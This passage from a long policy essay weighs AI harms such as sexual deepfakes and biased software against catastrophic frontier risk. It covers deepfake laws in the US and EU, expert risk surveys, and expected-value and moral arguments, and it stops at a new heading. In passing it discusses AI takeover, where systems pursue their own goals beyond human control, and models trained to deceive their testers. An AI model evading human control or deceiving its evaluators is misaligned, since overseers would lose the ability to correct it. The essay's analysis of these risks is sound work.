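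The Department of Justice has also used the Act to seize the domain names of websites that published fake nude pictures of famous women. Enforcement against platforms seems to have been milder so far. In May, the FTC sent warning letters to twelve nudify websites (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026). According to the FTC's template, these letters are not a formal finding that anyone has broken the law.

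One complaint in the letters is that the sites have no procedure for removal requests. A site that makes fake nude images of women for paying customers could apparently meet the Act's platform duty by adding a complaints form and deleting the images victims report. But victims can report only the images they know about, and a customer who has already downloaded one can post it elsewhere.

State laws fill some of the gaps, but inconsistently. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several criminalize creating an AI-generated intimate image but don't specify whether the creator is the person who typed the request, the company that runs the app, or the developer of the underlying model. A prosecutor can at least charge the user, but whether the law also covers the company matters more for prevention, because one company may serve thousands of users.

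### The European ban and the British offences

The European Union has gone further and banned the tools. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has since 2 December 2026 prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

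A company breaks the ban by offering a system designed to make such images, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. A company also breaks it if its system could foreseeably and repeatably make them and the company hasn't taken reasonable technical measures to prevent this. So a general-purpose image generator with no safeguards could be illegal even if its maker never advertised nudity. An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make this material.

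The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €700 million. That should be enough to make a large company install a filter, but fines are less of a threat to the anonymous owner of a website with no assets.

The EU took less than a year to ban a specific abuse by a mainstream product, which is fast for legislation. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 didn't include the ban. The Grok scandal followed around the new year, and by March 2026 the member states had added a ban to their negotiating position. The European Parliament included its own version, and the final regulation appeared in July.

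Enforcement is less advanced. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the EU's ban on AI nudification tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium had chosen a likely regulator, but its parliament hadn't set a date to vote on the law that would give the regulator its powers.

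The lack of a national regulator matters less for Grok than for smaller products. The same regulation gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms, and for systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Both descriptions seem to fit Grok on X. A small nudify app that uses another developer's model would normally fall to a national regulator, so a country without one has no one to enforce the rules against such apps.

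The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women also requires member states to make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake and then make it public, if this is likely to cause the victim serious harm. The maximum sentence must be at least a year in prison, and states have until June 2027 to comply. The directive doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it to himself, like the man in Öhman's puzzle.

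Britain has promised to make creating sexual deepfakes an offence. Sharing them already carries up to two years in prison there in the more serious cases. But a criminal offence doesn't remove the tools. Qiwei and colleagues report that after Britain made sharing a crime, abusers moved to encrypted apps and platforms that ignore the law. South Korea even criminalised possession, but the tools remained available.

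### Laws on frontier risk and bias

The main American laws on frontier AI risk are state laws that mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks and what they will do about them. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and may not punish whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

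New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

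| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | People who publish intimate images; platforms | Don't publish without consent; remove reported images within 48 hours | May 2025 (people), May 2026 (platforms) |
| AI Act ban (EU) | Makers and users of AI systems | Don't offer or use systems for sexual deepfakes; add reasonable safeguards | December 2026 |
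| AI Act rules on hiring and similar systems (EU) | Makers and users of those systems | Manage risks, including bias | December 2027 |
| SB 53 (California) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Independent yearly audits | January 2027 (audits from 2028) |

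The deepfake laws are stricter than the state laws on frontier AI because they ban an act or a product, and someone has already gone to prison under one of them. The state frontier laws would let a developer release a dangerous model as long as it published its plan, followed it and reported what went wrong. New York's largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is also tiny compared with the EU's fines for nudify tools. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, it would be 0.01% of turnover.

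Deepfake pornography is much easier to ban because everybody can recognise it and hardly anyone defends it, so the laws against it don't prove that legislators care more about it than about other AI harms. Nobody can write an equally simple ban on models that might deceive their testers, because researchers don't yet agree on how to detect such deception. The EU does, however, require makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce what it calls systemic risks, with fines of up to 3% of turnover.

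Frontier AI laws leave out sexual deepfakes almost by definition. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that made fake nude images of a million women, one at a time, would probably not qualify.

Of the three harms, bias has seen the biggest setback in legal protection this year. The EU regulation that banned nudify tools also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services, from August 2026 to December 2027.

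They did make bias easier to study. Companies may now process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. American researchers had to guess taxpayers' race from names and addresses to find the disparity in tax audits, so access to such data could make such disparities easier to find. But Cuatrecasas notes that the rule doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

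### How experts and companies rank the harms

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how much concern various scenarios deserve. False information, with deepfakes as the example, ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

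The survey measured how many researchers were concerned about each harm without asking them to choose between harms, so it doesn't show that experts put deepfakes above catastrophe. Someone can think that false information and engineered viruses both deserve extreme concern and still assign every spare researcher to viruses. The question was also about deception, so the answers don't show what the researchers thought of sexual deepfakes. The survey predates the Grok scandal and most of the recent evidence on frontier risk.

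In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues put sexual deepfakes in the same broad group as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They don't rank these harms either, and they don't say which should receive additional funding.

AI companies set priorities in their safety frameworks, which define when to add safeguards or hold a model back. According to Silva, these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. For each of these, a company names a level of capability at which it has to act. Most frameworks have no such level for discrimination. Nvidia is an exception, as it lists unlawful discrimination at scale and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use.

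Companies may still act against harms that these frameworks leave out. Most large companies forbid sexual deepfakes in their terms of use and try to block them with filters. But under a typical framework, evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon can stop its release, while a company can release a model despite evidence that it will produce fake nudes of strangers. A rule against such releases might have blocked Grok's image editing feature.

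### Neglected by safety, by ethics or by both?

AI safety in the narrow sense neglects sexual deepfakes, largely on purpose. People who want to prevent catastrophe don't regard this abuse as their subject, just as a cancer charity doesn't regard malaria as its own. Their neglect would be a fault only if they were the people best able to help. They may be for safeguards, on which Silva counted 124 papers in six years. A researcher who can stop a model from giving out bomb-making instructions knows a good deal about stopping it from producing nudes.

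The neglect of sexual deepfakes by AI ethics is more surprising, since the field exists to study harms of this kind. It has produced some research on them, such as Ding and colleagues' map of the technologies involved, which they presented at a conference that Silva classes under ethics and society. But fairness dominates the field, and its researchers are used to asking whether a system treats groups equally. Sexual deepfakes raise a different problem, because a nudify app that worked equally well on men and women would be fairer in that sense but would harm more people.

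The people who study sexual deepfakes most closely are often in neither camp. They are criminologists, lawyers, and researchers in computer security and human–computer interaction, and counts of AI papers mostly leave out their work. An AI conference with almost nothing on the subject therefore shows that few of the people who build and repair image generators are working on it, not that nobody is.

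The shortage is therefore mainly in technical prevention and enforcement. Few engineers work on protecting photographs from AI editing or on safeguards that keep working in open-weight models, and a Belgian regulator that has yet to receive its powers has few investigators. A year of work in either area would probably add more than another year spent drafting a law against sexual deepfakes, at least in the United States, Britain and the EU.

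Frontier risk has a similar shortage of specialists. Silva counted 28 papers on control, scheming and dangerous capabilities in six years. Even if the true number were ten times that, it would be less than a sixth of the number on fairness. Neglectedness is therefore a reason to fund work on either problem before more work on fairness, but it isn't a reason to choose one of the two over the other.

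## The argument that frontier risk should come first

Neglectedness doesn't decide between sexual deepfakes and frontier risk, because few engineers work on either. People who put frontier risk first usually rely on the size of the possible loss. Their argument has five premises:

1. A catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be a vastly larger loss than the harm from sexual deepfakes, biased software and similar products.
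2. The probability of such a catastrophe is not negligible.
3. Extra effort lowers that probability.
4. Funders and researchers can move effort between the problems.
5. Effort should go where it does the most expected good, which means the benefit if it works multiplied by the chance that it works.

They conclude that the next year of work should go to frontier risk.

The conclusion applies only to the next year. Once researchers have done the easiest work on frontier risk, another year of it will achieve less, and at some point the same reasoning would favour work on deepfakes.

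However, the argument leaves out how much extra work would lower the probability of a loss. Even if a loss would be enormous and is fairly likely, a year of work may lower that probability so little that the year would do more good elsewhere. Much of the dispute is about how large a reduction is enough.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by multiplying three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness matters because an extra million dollars is a large increase for a small field and a tiny one for a large field. As a formula:

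good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage solved per 1% more money) × (percentage more money per extra dollar)

Suppose one problem destroys a million healthy years of life and already gets $100 million, while another destroys 100,000 and gets $5 million. Suppose also that 1% more funding would solve 0.1% of either problem. An extra million dollars would be a 1% increase for the larger problem, saving 1,000 healthy years, and a 20% increase for the smaller one, saving 2,000. The money does more good on the smaller problem because that problem is more neglected.

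Frontier risk has a huge advantage in scale. The rough estimate for sexual deepfakes, based on the ten-country survey, was between 77,000 and 4 million healthy years lost. If 8 billion people died with 40 years left each, the loss would be 320 billion years. Even a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of 3.2 billion years, which is 800 times the higher estimate for deepfakes. (The true ratio is lower, since the survey left out children and most of the world.)

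Frontier risk could lose this advantage if it is harder to reduce than consumer harms. Grok posted far fewer revealing images on X within two weeks of the first restrictions, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI system will stay under human control.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a million dollars of research on loss of control lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten million. Among 8 billion people, that prevents 800 expected deaths. If each person would have lived another 40 years without the extinction, the research saves 32,000 expected life-years.

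Suppose also that a million dollars of work against sexual deepfakes keeps 2,000 people from becoming victims, and that each avoids a harm as bad as losing 0.05 healthy years, or about 18 days. The work would then save the equivalent of 100 healthy years.

Frontier risk comes out ahead by 320 to 1, but that result depends on an invented figure for the reduction in risk, one in 10 million. The ranking flips if the real reduction is less than about one in 3.2 billion, and nobody has measured it. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to estimate what such spending achieves, rates natural experiments as "unlikely" and randomised trials as "impossible", since a proper trial would need a large number of similar planets.

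A rough alternative to the invented figure comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones. Jones starts from a 1% risk of extinction, half of which spending could remove. In his baseline case, spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that half, or 0.25 percentage points. US GDP is about $29 trillion a year, so the average million dollars would lower the risk by about one in 12 billion. That reduction is about 1,200 times smaller than the invented figure, which is enough to reverse the ranking.

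The table shows how the example changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Years saved, frontier risk | Years saved, sexual deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 32,000 | 100 |
| Each victim avoids the loss of a whole healthy year | 32,000 | 2,000 |
| The funder counts only Britain's 69 million people, and all the victims are British | 276 | 100 |
| A million dollars lowers extinction risk by one in 12 billion | 27 | 100 |

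Jones assumed this effectiveness and didn't measure it. The first few million dollars spent on a problem should achieve far more than the average million out of $29 trillion, so the last row probably understates what a small grant would achieve. But one guess about effectiveness gives 32,000 years and another gives 27, so the example can't show that frontier risk comes first.

Donors who could give to anything can also compare both projects with global health charities. A reader's comment on the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) points out that some of these charities save a life for about $5,000. At that rate, a million dollars would save 200 lives, or 8,000 years of life at 40 years each. That is 80 times what the deepfake project achieves and a quarter of what the frontier project achieves. Health charities would therefore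 beat frontier research if the invented reduction in risk were just over four times too large. A donor who rejects the deepfake project because of this kind of calculation should be prepared to reject frontier research for the same reason.

### Is the loss really that much larger?

Some critics think the loss looks overwhelming only because advocates count people who don't exist yet. Loi and colleagues object that if we multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, no present harm can compare. Some longtermist arguments do work this way, but the example above counted only people alive today.

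In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also reject the longtermist argument as a guide for democratic governments. They object that it would justify reducing existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes.

Jones does a calculation of this kind. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over twenty years, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, without adjusting for how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%.

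Jones's fuller model gives a baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which looks too high because it adds up to more than one and a half years' GDP, while Jones values the removable part of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP. In any case, a calculation like this can show that society should spend more on frontier risk, but not that frontier risk should come before deepfakes, since work on each could be worth more than it costs.

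Another objection is that losing control of AI might not kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the takeover or shortly afterwards. If a takeover killed one person in ten, the saving in the example would fall from 32,000 years to 3,200, which is still 32 times the saving from the deepfake project. The estimate also leaves out what the survivors would lose, which Christiano calls the end of human self-determination.

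Counting healthy years also leaves out much of what makes a sexual deepfake wrong, since making one without consent wrongs a woman even if she never suffers. We could count the wrong as well as the harm, but to close the gap in the example, the two together would have to be as bad as losing 16 years of life for each victim, and few people would put them that high. Someone who thinks violations of rights can't be weighed against years of life will object to the method, whatever the number.

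### How likely is a catastrophe?

Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on human feedback, recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), published in November. He thinks the risk is significantly higher if developers move at full speed. Wells reports that in lectures in Toronto a week earlier, Christiano had called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin writes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) that Christiano's view changed partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

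Most experts seem to give lower numbers. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. These are the median expert's answers from May and June 2026:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
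| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The panel's figures aren't directly comparable with Christiano's, because a takeover could kill less than a tenth of humanity and the panel answered before the mathematical results that alarmed him. But even the panel's lowest figure isn't negligible, since a 0.08% chance of at least 800 million deaths means at least 640,000 expected deaths.

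Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5% on a similar question, asked of the audience at a Harvard event before it began. The audience was presumably more worried than most people, since they had chosen to attend an event about extinction.

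Past accuracy doesn't show whom to believe, either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, disagree with the view behind the most alarming forecasts. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. They also see a growing gap in AI capabilities between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

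If they are right, people will have more time to notice failures and correct them. That is a reason for a lower estimate than Christiano's, but it doesn't make the risk negligible, and Kapoor and colleagues don't treat it as negligible. They want a wide range of defences besides alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), and they call society's resilience the most neglected. Their position is therefore more relevant to which work against frontier risk to fund than to whether to fund any.

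An older argument for putting present harms first now looks weaker. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepted that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous but called it remote, so it concluded that researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms. It said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. The hundreds of mathematical results make it much harder to argue that there is plenty of time, even if agents still write poor research papers.

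Loi and colleagues' more basic complaint is that the published percentages are personal judgments. We can learn the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but nobody can observe many worlds that built superintelligence. They argue that putting the percentages into formulas makes them look more scientific than they are.

In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replies that people who manage risks often have nothing better than rough estimates of probability. Before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, its engineers had no large trials to learn from. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed after the accident put the risk at about one in 100. The managers still had to decide whether to launch, and refusing to estimate the risk wouldn't have made the shuttle safer.

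Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price suggests the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit for a threat to the whole species. Every estimate above is thousands of times higher. The principle is a good reason to take frontier risk seriously, but it doesn't determine which problem should get the next year of work. Price wants people to work on both short-term and long-term risks.

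### Does more effort lower the risk?

A high probability of catastrophe can weaken the case for a research grant. Christiano sees perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry doesn't slow down, so a three-year project that starts now may finish too late. According to Patel, Christiano also thinks no current approach to alignment has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

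Christiano most wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin reports that Christiano expects the security work to take months at least, and possibly six to twelve. A company's board or a government could order such a pause, but a foundation with a million dollars can only argue for one. Even if a few powerful people could reduce a large risk, another researcher may not be able to reduce it by much.

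Safety research can also backfire. The human-feedback training that Christiano helped invent made language models better at following instructions, but it also helped turn them into popular products, which brought in money for building stronger ones. Critics of the safety field argue that this sped up the AI race. A project that is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount has an expected benefit of zero.

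People who favour frontier work can reply that a deeply uncertain project can still have a large expected value. Suppose a funder thinks there is only a 1% chance that the invented figure of one in ten million is right, and a 99% chance that the money achieves nothing. The expected saving is still 320 years, more than three times the saving from the deepfake project. To prefer the deepfake project on these numbers, the funder would have to be even more sceptical or think that the frontier research could do harm.

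That reply has some merit, but it makes weak projects too easy to defend. Funders who compare many speculative projects and choose the one with the highest estimate will tend to choose an overestimated one. The rougher the estimates, the larger this error. A funder should therefore reduce the speculative figure before comparing it with a better-supported one, though nobody can say by exactly how much.

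*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* recommends estimating intermediate results, and researchers can measure some of these. For example, they can train a model to deceive its testers and see how often a new test catches it. But someone still has to guess how much a better test lowers the chance of catastrophe, and that guess could eliminate most of the factor of 320.

The deepfake figure is invented too, and nobody has shown that a million dollars protects 2,000 people. But a funder could test it, for instance by comparing how many pupils report fake nudes in schools with and without a prevention programme. If the programme fails, the funder can stop paying for it. Funders of frontier research seldom get such clear feedback, because a year without a catastrophe would probably have passed without one even if the research had not been done.

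### Can effort move between the problems?

A foundation can move its money to a new cause more easily than a person can move their skills. A criminologist who has spent fifteen years interviewing victims of sexual violence knows how to win their trust, what makes them report abuse and which police procedures discourage them. If she switched to alignment research, she would be a beginner who needed supervision from people the field can hardly spare.

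Even at the invented ratio, she could do less good by moving. If frontier research does 320 times as much good, she would need to be only a little over 1/320 as productive as an established researcher to do more good there. But this assumes that small contributions have proportionate value, which isn't always true in research. A beginner who produces nothing useful and takes up a senior researcher's time does less good than if she had stayed, whatever the ratio.

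Other people could switch to frontier risk much more easily. An engineer who builds filters for image generators already knows how models learn and how users get around safeguards. A doctoral student who hasn't chosen a subject could study loss of control without giving up much. The argument applies better to them, and to a foundation's next hire, than to specialists in sexual violence.

Money can be hard to move as well. A mother who gives to a helpline because it removed fake pictures of her daughter wouldn't necessarily give the same money to alignment research if the helpline closed. A ministry may not be allowed to spend a policing budget on testing AI models. (Whether work on one problem has in practice taken resources from the other is a separate question.)

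When effort can't move, the comparison doesn't matter. Closing the helpline would then hurt its callers without making anyone safer from AI.

### Can many small chances outweigh one serious claim?

A funder could accept everything so far and still deny that effort should go where it does the most expected good, because that rule adds up benefits to different people as if one person received them all.

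The philosopher John Taurek attacked this way of adding in 1977, in *Should the Numbers Count?* In his example, someone has a dose of a drug that can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek argued that we aren't obliged to save the five just because there are more of them, because each of the six stands to lose one life and nobody suffers five deaths. He would toss a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance.

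Most philosophers think Taurek went too far, but many share the worry about adding up small benefits. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him immediately would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his. He thinks we should compare people's claims one at a time, rather than weigh the technician's pain against the viewers' total disappointment.

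In the invented example, this way of comparing seems to favour the deepfake project. Lowering each person's risk of death by one in ten million adds about two minutes to an expected 40 years of life, while each person protected from a deepfake gains the equivalent of 18 days. The frontier project comes out ahead only if the two-minute gains are added together across 8 billion people.

But this comparison is inconsistent, because it multiplies the loss from extinction by its probability while treating the harm to deepfake victims as certain. Before the abuse happens, nobody knows who the 2,000 victims will be. If they could be any of the roughly 550 million adults in the ten surveyed countries, the deepfake project gives each adult a gain of less than six seconds, compared with two minutes from reducing extinction risk. Comparing individual claims therefore favours deepfake work most clearly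 when the victims are already known, such as a woman whose fake pictures are online now.

We could also ignore the probabilities and compare what each person might lose. Frontier risk then clearly comes first, because death is worse than almost anything a deepfake does to someone. Extinction would kill people who each have a claim of their own, including every victim of a sexual deepfake, so the argument doesn't depend on adding up many small losses.

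The objection depends on whether a small chance of death gives someone a small claim or a serious one. If a million people each faced a separate one-in-a-million risk, about one of them would probably die, and it would be strange to ignore that death because each person's risk was small. Extinction is different because everyone's risk is linked. The frontier project in the example would almost certainly save nobody, with a one in ten million chance of saving everybody, which isn't clear from the phrase "800 expected deaths".

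Some people find it reckless to spend money on such long odds when the same money could almost certainly help someone. They compare it to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minuscule chance of it seems worth the money. Price answers that nobody's estimate of the risk from AI is tiny. That supports taking frontier risk seriously, but not necessarily funding one small project, which may change the risk only slightly even if the risk itself is 10%. A defender can reply that thousands of such projects together might change it a great deal, and that someone has to pay for each of them.

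The objection no longer holds for someone who could change the risk substantially. With the figures in the example, anyone who could lower the risk of extinction by more than one in 800 would give each person alive a larger benefit than each deepfake victim gets. A government that could cut the risk from 10% to 9% would give everyone almost five months of life.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

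Most people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A surgeon may not kill one patient to use his organs for five others, but a surgeon who has time to save only five of six patients does nothing wrong by letting the sixth die. Loi and colleagues similarly argue that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights.

This principle limits what people may do to others, but it doesn't rank the good causes they may support. A charity that funds alignment research instead of a deepfake helpline may have chosen badly, but it hasn't violated the victims' rights, because it hasn't made fake nudes of anyone.

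A company that runs an image generator is in a different position, because its product makes the pictures. It can't excuse removing a safeguard by spending the savings on alignment, just as a factory can't make up for poisoning a river by donating to a hospital.

The duty not to cause harm also applies to extinction. A company that builds a system it thinks has a 10% chance of taking over the world exposes 8 billion people to that risk, and almost none of them agreed to it. The duty therefore gives the company reason both to withdraw a tool that makes fake nudes of strangers and to delay a model it can't control. It can do both without deciding which problem to assign its next researcher to.

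### Fairness to people already wronged

When fake pictures of a woman are circulating, she may think others owe her help, even if the money could do more good elsewhere. Courts apply this principle when they compensate an injured worker even though the money could buy more health in another country.

Sexual deepfakes are also unfair, since the women they harm aren't the customers who benefit. Biased hiring software can add to disadvantages that the people it's biased against already face. A calculation that only adds up harms and benefits gives no extra weight to either fact.

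But fairness to past victims is a much stronger reason to remove images, compensate people and prosecute offenders than to do research. A better safeguard in next year's image generator will protect other women, but it won't undo the harm to past victims. A researcher choosing between work on sexual deepfakes and work on loss of control can seldom give past victims what they are owed.

The risk of extinction is unfairly distributed too. A farmer in Malawi has no say over what AI companies in California build and may get little benefit from it, but if it caused human extinction, the farmer would die just as the companies' shareholders would. A five-year-old would lose far more years of life than the executives who took the risk. Someone who cares about fairness therefore has reasons to work on both problems.

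### Developers, governments and donors

These objections put very different demands on different people.

Developers have the strictest obligations. A company that lets its product make sexual deepfakes owes the people depicted safeguards and a quick way to get the images removed, and it should treat both as a normal business expense. Its work on frontier risk doesn't replace that obligation. It may still assign most of its other safety researchers to frontier risk, especially if it is building the models that create that risk.

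Governments have wider duties because they owe their citizens protection from crime. A police force that refused to investigate sexual deepfakes because extinction matters more would deny victims the protection everybody else gets. Governments also cause some present harms themselves, as the US tax authority did when it audited Black taxpayers at several times the rate of others. A government should fix its own systems even if the money could prevent more harm elsewhere.

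A government can also reasonably give extra weight to its own citizens. For Britain, this shrinks the advantage of frontier risk in the invented example from a factor of 320 to about three. But governments have powers that foundations lack. The United States could force its AI companies to slow down, and if that lowered the risk by even one percentage point, each American would gain far more than 18 days. For that decision, both the total benefit and the individual claims favour acting on frontier risk.

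The priority argument is strongest for a private donor, who usually hasn't wronged the victims and isn't responsible for policing. Fairness still matters if the donor's fortune came from a company whose product made the images, because part of the money may be owed to the people in them. Other donors can choose frontier risk for its higher expected benefit, provided they have some reason to think their particular grant lowers the risk enough. If their only reason is that extinction would be terrible, they can't yet tell whether their million dollars would save 32,000 years of life or 27.

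## Whether work on deepfakes and bias takes resources from frontier risk

Work on sexual deepfakes and biased software takes resources from frontier risk only if work on frontier risk would otherwise have had more people or money. If the work on deepfakes and bias stopped, its resources wouldn't automatically go to frontier risk. A helpline's donors might give to a women's refuge instead, and a fairness researcher might move into medical statistics.

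Work on deepfakes and bias could take resources from work on frontier risk in several ways. Researchers and grants that would have gone to loss of control could go to deepfakes instead. Legislators could pass an easy law on deepfakes and feel that they have dealt with AI. People who dislike work on bias could turn against everything called AI safety. Exaggerated warnings about deepfakes could also make the public doubt later warnings about catastrophe.

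### Researchers and grants

Nobody seems to have tracked how many researchers would have studied frontier risk if they hadn't taken up a present harm. Silva's count of safety papers grew eightfold between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that work on present harms isn't crowding out safety research, though safety research might have grown even faster without the competition.

In 2025 the British government dropped bias from the remit of its AI institute, which provides a rough test of whether work on bias takes resources from frontier risk. If many of the institute's staff had been working on bias, the change should have freed them for frontier risk. But Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work had never centred on bias, so the change probably freed few staff.

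Gabriel Alfour designed the current strategy of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). When ControlAI was raising money, funders repeatedly asked why it didn't do something less controversial. Alfour thinks the AI safety community has spent a decade finding clever reasons not to tell the public and politicians about the risk of extinction, and that this has taken money and talent from groups that do.

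However, most of the rival projects Alfour lists are about frontier risk. They include testing models for dangerous abilities, interpretability research and the safety teams inside AI companies. Someone who accepts Alfour's account should worry much more about these than about deepfake research, which gets far less of the field's money.

In the clearest cases of frontier-risk effort going to deepfakes, frontier-risk groups chose to work on them. In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, launched a Campaign to Ban Deepfakes. According to the institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*, the campaign's partners included ControlAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and women's rights organisations. The AI groups could have spent the staff time they put into the campaign on frontier risk. Whether the campaign set back frontier-risk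 work overall depends on how much it helped these groups' later work.

### Do easy laws replace hard ones?

California is a counterexample to the worry that politicians will pass an easy law on a present harm and move on. In its 2025 session it passed both the first American state law on AI companion chatbots, a typical present-harm measure, and SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. The US Congress fits the worry better, since it passed the Take It Down Act that year but no comparable law on frontier AI. But Congress had passed no such law before the Take It Down Act either.

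Industry lobbying probably draws more of politicians' attention away from frontier risk than work on deepfakes and bias does. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI in Britain between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the science department, which then ran AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI, which campaigned against deepfakes and now campaigns against superintelligence, had about one meeting with a minister in that time, and none at the science department.

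### Political hostility to work on bias

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in 2025 that AI ethics had "poisoned the well" for work on existential risk. He said the Trump administration and many members of Congress had come to associate the word "safety" with ideas they rejected. In his view, they would engage with the risk of extinction if someone could explain it to them, but the word made it hard to get them to listen.

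This is plausible, and it resembles the fear about "woke AI" that Albergotti reported a year earlier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered both testing of the most powerful models and protection against discrimination. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including the testing rules.

But the administration may simply have disliked regulation. In December 2025 it also set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan interprets the history since Biden's order differently from Mowshowitz. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other even though they seldom cooperate.

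In Britain, ministers cut work on bias but kept work on frontier risk, so hostility to the bias work didn't spread. Work on sexual deepfakes has met little of this hostility anywhere, and Trump himself signed the Take It Down Act. If Mowshowitz is right, people who want to protect frontier work have a reason to keep it separate from work on bias, but hardly any reason to separate it from work on deepfakes.

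### Exaggerated warnings

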